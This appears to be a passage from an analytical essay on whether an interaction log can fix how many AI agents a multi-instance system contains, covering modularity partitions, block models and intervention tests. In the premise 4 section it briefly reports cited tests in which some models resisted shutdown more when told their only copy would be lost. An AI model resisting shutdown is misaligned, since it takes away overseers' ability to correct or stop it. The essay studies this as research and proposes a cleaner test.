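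Rounding can undo the effect of weights. Suppose teammates exchange an average of 1.2 messages an hour, and linked instances from neighbouring teams exchange 1.0. If the analyst rounds to whole numbers, both rates become 1, and the best partition changes from 24 groups to 12.

| Preparation of the log | Nodes | Groups in the best partition |
|---|---|---|
| Instances as nodes, any contact as a link | 120 | 12 |
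| Sessions as nodes, two per instance | 240 | 24, each from two teams |
| One account per team as a node | 24 | 5 |
| Log ends before any message between teams | 120 | 24 |
| Weights of 1.2 within teams and 1.0 between them | 120 | 24 |
| The same weights, rounded | 120 | 12 |

Rounding halves the number of groups here, whereas in Morea's collaboration network it affected which partitions tied for the best score. An analyst who reported the near-optimal set would notice the alternative, because with a tolerance of 0.0038 the set contains both the 24 teams and the twelve pairs, before and after rounding. Reporting the set would not help the analyst notice a poor choice of nodes, because every partition in it divides the nodes chosen at the start.

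## The argument that a log fixes no single agent count

Even after an analyst has chosen the 120 instances as nodes and any contact as a link, there is an argument that the log can't yield one number of agents:

1. The way to find agent boundaries in a log is to score possible groupings of the instances.
2. Many groupings score almost equally well.
3. These groupings contain different numbers of groups.
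4. Nothing else selects among them.

Therefore, the log fixes no single number of agents.

This argument is a reconstruction. Good and colleagues make a similar argument about modules rather than agents. They accept that a best partition always exists, but argue that without external information we can't tell which of the many good partitions is scientifically meaningful. They add that needing such information "defeats the purpose of identifying modules automatically from connectivity data alone". Their argument supports premises 2 and 4, but premises 1 and 3, which make the reconstruction about counting agents, need separate support.

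The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that a very small difference in score is no reason to prefer one grouping to another. If we always chose a partition with the highest score, however small its lead, the score would determine the count. On the ring, that count would be 12, because both of the best partitions have 12 groups.

### Three things the conclusion could mean

The most modest reading is that we can't tell from this log how many agents there are. A phone company's call records may not reveal whether two numbers belong to the same person, even though there is a fact of the matter. This reading requires only that the log doesn't determine the count, so it could be true even if premise 1 is false. If agency depends on goals that the log doesn't record, the count is unknown even if no groupings nearly tie.

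A much stronger reading is that there is no fact about how many agents there are. This is true only if nothing determines a count, including the model's weights, the operator's records and the results of experiments that nobody has carried out. Near-ties in one score, calculated from one log, are far too little evidence to show that.

One could also conclude that the count depends on the question. This can be true even without near-ties, if several reasonable questions have definite but different answers. Peixoto gives an example with a random network in which 13 nodes have 20 links each and 230 nodes have one. Someone trying to contain an epidemic would find it useful to know that removing just 13 links breaks the network into 13 pieces. But someone who wants to explain why the links are there should report a single group, because the links were placed purely by chance.

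| Conclusion | Premises 1 to 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The count is unknown from this log | One way to reach it, but not the only one | Nothing in the log selects |
| There is no fact about the count | Needed, and premise 1 must mean that a boundary is nothing more than a good score | Nothing anywhere selects |
| The count depends on the question | Not needed | Not needed, because the question selects |

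### Premise 1: agents as groupings

Premise 1 treats an agent as a kind of community, but agency may depend on causes or goals instead. For example, *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, defines an agent as an open physical system that maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that originate inside it. A group can have dense links without meeting either condition.

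Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue for counting agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then one can take the punishment while the other keeps the profits, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The count changes from two to one, although nothing in the example depends on how often the twins talk.

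A defender of premise 1 could reply that modularity is the wrong score, and that a better one would measure agency directly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides something like this. It treats a group as one agent if a model of the group as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions.

They tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizens differ in how much pollution they want. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and calculated the new outcome. They then tried to predict it using a model with only five agents, one per country, and compared the result with a baseline that assumed the change had no effect.

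The result depended on the voting rule. The model's error was 95.0% lower than the baseline's under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, a rule that charges voters for their effect on others, and 88.6% lower under median voting, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. A country of the same citizens can therefore behave much like one agent under one rule and not under another. The random case is harder to interpret because no model can predict which citizen will be drawn, which adds error whether or not the country has anything like a goal.

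This reply keeps the idea of scoring groupings, but the score requires interventions, so an analyst can't calculate it from the log. Jørgensen and colleagues also scored only the division into five countries, not alternatives such as two blocs, so it is unknown whether many groupings would score almost equally well. The results are also a matter of degree, so someone would have to decide how small the error must be for a country to count as one agent. That decision would play the same role as the tolerance for modularity.

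The analyst could instead infer the goals from the messages, but only with further assumptions, according to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). All behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally, and one can even describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill. Jørgensen and colleagues deal with this by defining a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour changes with circumstances, but a log may not contain the relevant changes.

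Links are still useful evidence, because instances that pursue a common goal often have reason to exchange messages. Premise 1 is probably false as an account of agents' boundaries, but it is reasonable as advice on where to look for agents.

### Premise 2: almost equal scores

On the ring, the agent count given by the best partition changes with the resolution parameter γ and with the number of teams elsewhere on the ring, which have little to do with the teams themselves. This is a problem for the simplest objection to premise 2, that we should take the best partition and ignore the others.

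A better objection is that a small gap in score can be strong evidence. When we fitted γ to the ring using a block model, merging two neighbouring teams made the observed network about two million times less likely. If all 103,682 partitions into single teams and neighbouring pairs were equally likely before we saw the network, and the fitted rates were correct, the partition into 24 single teams would be about 80,000 times as likely as all the others combined.

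Premise 2 is therefore true of the ring under ordinary modularity but false under the fitted score. Anyone who keeps the premise has to explain why γ should be 1, and there is no good reason beyond convention.

The best reply is that the ring is unusually simple. Real logs may not meet the block model's assumptions that groups are similar and links are independent, and several very different partitions may fit the same log about equally well. An analyst therefore has to check premise 2 for each log.

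Even if the check leaves only one partition, that result is evidence about where links are likely, not direct evidence that each group is an agent.

### Premise 3: different numbers of groups

Near-optimal partitions can have different boundaries but the same number of groups. For example, each courier on the ring can join the team on either side, but there are always 24 groups. Premise 3 therefore doesn't follow from premise 2, and an analyst has to show it separately.

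The argument holds for the original ring, since the count ranges from 12 to 24. But a range may still be enough to answer the analyst's question. If a contract allows up to 30 groups on the system, every count in that range complies. If the limit is 20, the analyst can't tell whether the operator has exceeded it.

The argument also applies when the total is stable, because investigators often want to know how many agents took part in something, and that number can still vary. Suppose the two couriers on either side of team 1 leak a document. If both belong to team 1, only one group was involved. In the other three possible assignments, two groups were. All four assignments have a total of 24 groups, so a report that gave only the total would leave out the disagreement that matters to the investigators.

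### Premise 4: what else could select

Premise 4 is the easiest to challenge, because an operator usually knows much more than who exchanged messages with whom. The operator may have identifiers for each instance and records of shared memory and permissions, and may be able to run experiments.

Identifiers can establish how many instances are running, much as METR's transcripts did in the Hugging Face incident, but only if they identify instances rather than machines. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that several machines may handle different parts of one conversation, and one graphics processor can handle many conversations at once.

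But identifiers don't determine how many agents the instances compose. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI agent that creates 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Even with complete records of all 18 instances, we could still ask whether they are one agent or 18. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into agents with stable and coherent goals. A register of owners could provide thin identification for the ring by showing that one company runs all 120 instances, but it would not show whether those instances share a goal.

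Shared memory and permissions are closer to what we need. If five teammates write to one memory and can all spend from one budget, they can more easily act as a unit. But colleagues in an office also share files and budgets while pursuing their own careers.

Arbel and colleagues think that permissions could eventually become a reliable guide to the number of agents. They propose "A-corps", legal entities that humans own and AI systems run. Each would have its own money and computing power, and a secure certificate for its actions. They expect the AI systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because a mistake could lose them their resources. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. A registry would list the A-corps, so their number would be definite. It would equal the number of agents only if the AI systems running each A-corp did share the same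 goals and no group with one goal ran several A-corps.

Experiments are the most serious challenge to premise 4. In the formal account by Kenton and colleagues, changing an incentive and seeing who adapts can reveal which decisions belong to the same agent. An experiment could also vary whether copies of an instance survive. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which some models resisted shutdown more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves. But the models may have resisted more simply because the warning made shutdown sound permanent. A better test would tell every instance that it will stop for good and vary only whether other copies keep running.

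None of this makes the log enough to settle the count, because the log won't contain an experiment's results until somebody runs the experiment. The argument therefore shows that the count is unknown from this log, but not that there is no fact about the count, since an experiment might reveal one.

### Limits of experiments

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that when one instance makes two independent decisions, no experiment can show whether one agent made both or two agents made one each. They assume, as a convention, that independent decisions belong to separate agents. Under that assumption, an instance that schedules meetings and tests software, with no connection between the two tasks, would count as two agents.

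*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies another problem with the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, which needs special "mechanism" variables that represent how each ordinary variable depends on the others. The same causal model can be written with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent in one version but not in the other. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical and not usable in practice.

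Two different agent counts can also fit the same experiments. In the actor-critic example, a detailed model contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single reward-seeking agent. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the coarser model is an exact simplification of the detailed one, so both make the same predictions for every intervention the coarser model can represent. More experiments of this kind would never favour one count over the other.

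In this case, there are two agents at one level of detail and one at the other. Both statements are true, so it would be misleading to say that there is no fact about the count.

Abel and colleagues generalize this point. They argue that we can't decide whether a system is an agent without first choosing where its boundary lies, which variables could be causes, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame, describe them as arbitrary, and leave open how to make them well.

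*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. It proposes an objective test under which only systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing can have agency. But a necessary condition can only rule candidates out. If a team and each of its members all pass, we can't use the test to decide whether to count the team, its members, or both.

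The objection is right that a count shouldn't depend on an observer's whim. It is less worrying for a count to depend on the question asked, because once someone has stated the question, the answer can be wrong. If someone asks how many instances are running, 24 is a false answer, even though it is the correct number of teams.

### What would favour 24, 12 or 1 on the ring

All 103,682 partitions into single teams and neighbouring pairs keep every team whole and have between 12 and 24 groups. They differ only in which neighbours they merge.

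The range from 12 to 24 does not bound the number of agents, because it leaves out 120 and 1, which are both reasonable answers. They fall outside the range because the corresponding divisions of the links have low modularity, which counts against them only if agents are communities.

To get evidence about agents, the analyst could make one instance's work more valuable and see which instances adapt, testing each while holding the others' policies fixed. Every instance also needs some way to affect that work, because one on the far side of the ring might otherwise care about it and still have no reason to change its behaviour. If the instances shared a budget, each could help by spending less and leaving more money for that work.

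| Who adapts when one instance's work becomes more valuable | Number of agents it favours, if repeated around the ring |
|---|---|
| Only that instance | 120 |
| All five members of its team | 24 |
| Its team and one neighbouring team, always in the same pairs | 12 |
| All 120 instances | 1 |

The test has to cover the whole ring, because one pair of teams responding together settles only one boundary. Some teams could act alone and others in pairs, in which case the count could be any number from 12 to 24.

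Cutting the link between two teams can help show why they behave alike. They may be coordinating through messages, or both may be running the same model on similar tasks. If they stop behaving alike after the cut, the messages probably mattered. But the cut may also change the number of agents, since two teams that formed one agent by coordinating may become two without the link. Changing an incentive while leaving the links in place avoids this problem.

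Some findings would leave the number of agents undetermined even with perfect data. Suppose several teams form a ring, and each team's joint choice counts as a single decision. Each team's work affects its own result and the next team's, and each team cares half as much about the next team's result as about its own. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues connects team 1 with team 2's result, team 2 with team 3's, and so on around the ring. It therefore returns one agent, although no team cares about more than two results.

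The approach of Jørgensen and colleagues would probably favour 24 agents. A model with 24 agents predicts every team's choices. A model of the whole ring as one agent would need a goal that reproduces every team's priorities. If that goal is a weighted sum of the 24 results, each result needs twice the weight of the next. Around the full ring, the first weight would have to be 2²⁴ times itself, which is impossible for positive weights. The experimental results would be the same in both cases, and the count would depend on the definition of an agent.

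### What a report of an agent count should state

Each objection points to something that a reader needs to know before using a count.

The report should first specify the unit counted. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that distinguishes six ways to think of an AI "self": as weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system with its surrounding tools and context. A reader therefore can't know from the word "agent" alone what the analyst counted. The report should also specify what counts as a link and over what period.

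The purpose determines which unit is useful, and sometimes whether a count is needed at all. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that individual AI systems are hard to count when people can clone or fork them, and considers estimating total computation instead. This avoids deciding where one individual ends and another begins, but the total still needs to be interpreted. An operator planning electricity use could reasonably choose this measure, but a court deciding whom to deter would still need to identify individual agents.

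The analyst should justify the choice of both score and tolerance. A tolerance can be justified by expressing it as odds. With the fitted block model, the analyst might keep every partition at most 20 times less likely than the best one. On the ring, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.0021 in the score. Merging two teams worsens the score by 0.0101, so only the partition into 24 teams remains. Ordinary modularity has no such conversion, so the analyst should give the range of counts for more than one tolerance.

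A report on the ring could contain the following:

| Item | Ordinary modularity | Fitted block model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Instances, with any contact as a link | The same |
| Purpose | To find groups worth testing as possible agents | The same |
| Score | Modularity with γ = 1 | Modularity with γ = 4.0 |
| Tolerance | 0.002, then 0.0038 | Odds of 20 to 1, or 0.0021 |
| Range | 12 to 18 groups, then 12 to 24 | 24 groups |
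| Stable groupings | No team is split | Each team is its own group |

The two columns give different ranges, and the report should show both and explain why one is preferable. Here the fitted model's range is preferable because its γ comes from the data. Both columns count groups of instances, and the report should not call these groups agents unless someone has tested how they respond to incentives.

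If the analyst has tested only part of the system, the report should say which part. Suppose three of 24 teams each respond as one agent and nobody has tested the other 21, which contain 105 instances. If every instance belongs to exactly one agent, the tested teams account for three agents and the remaining instances could form anywhere from one to 105, so the total is between 4 and 108. To narrow this to 24, the analyst would have to assume that each untested team also responds as one agent. That may be reasonable if all the teams run the same model with similar instructions, but the report should state the assumption.
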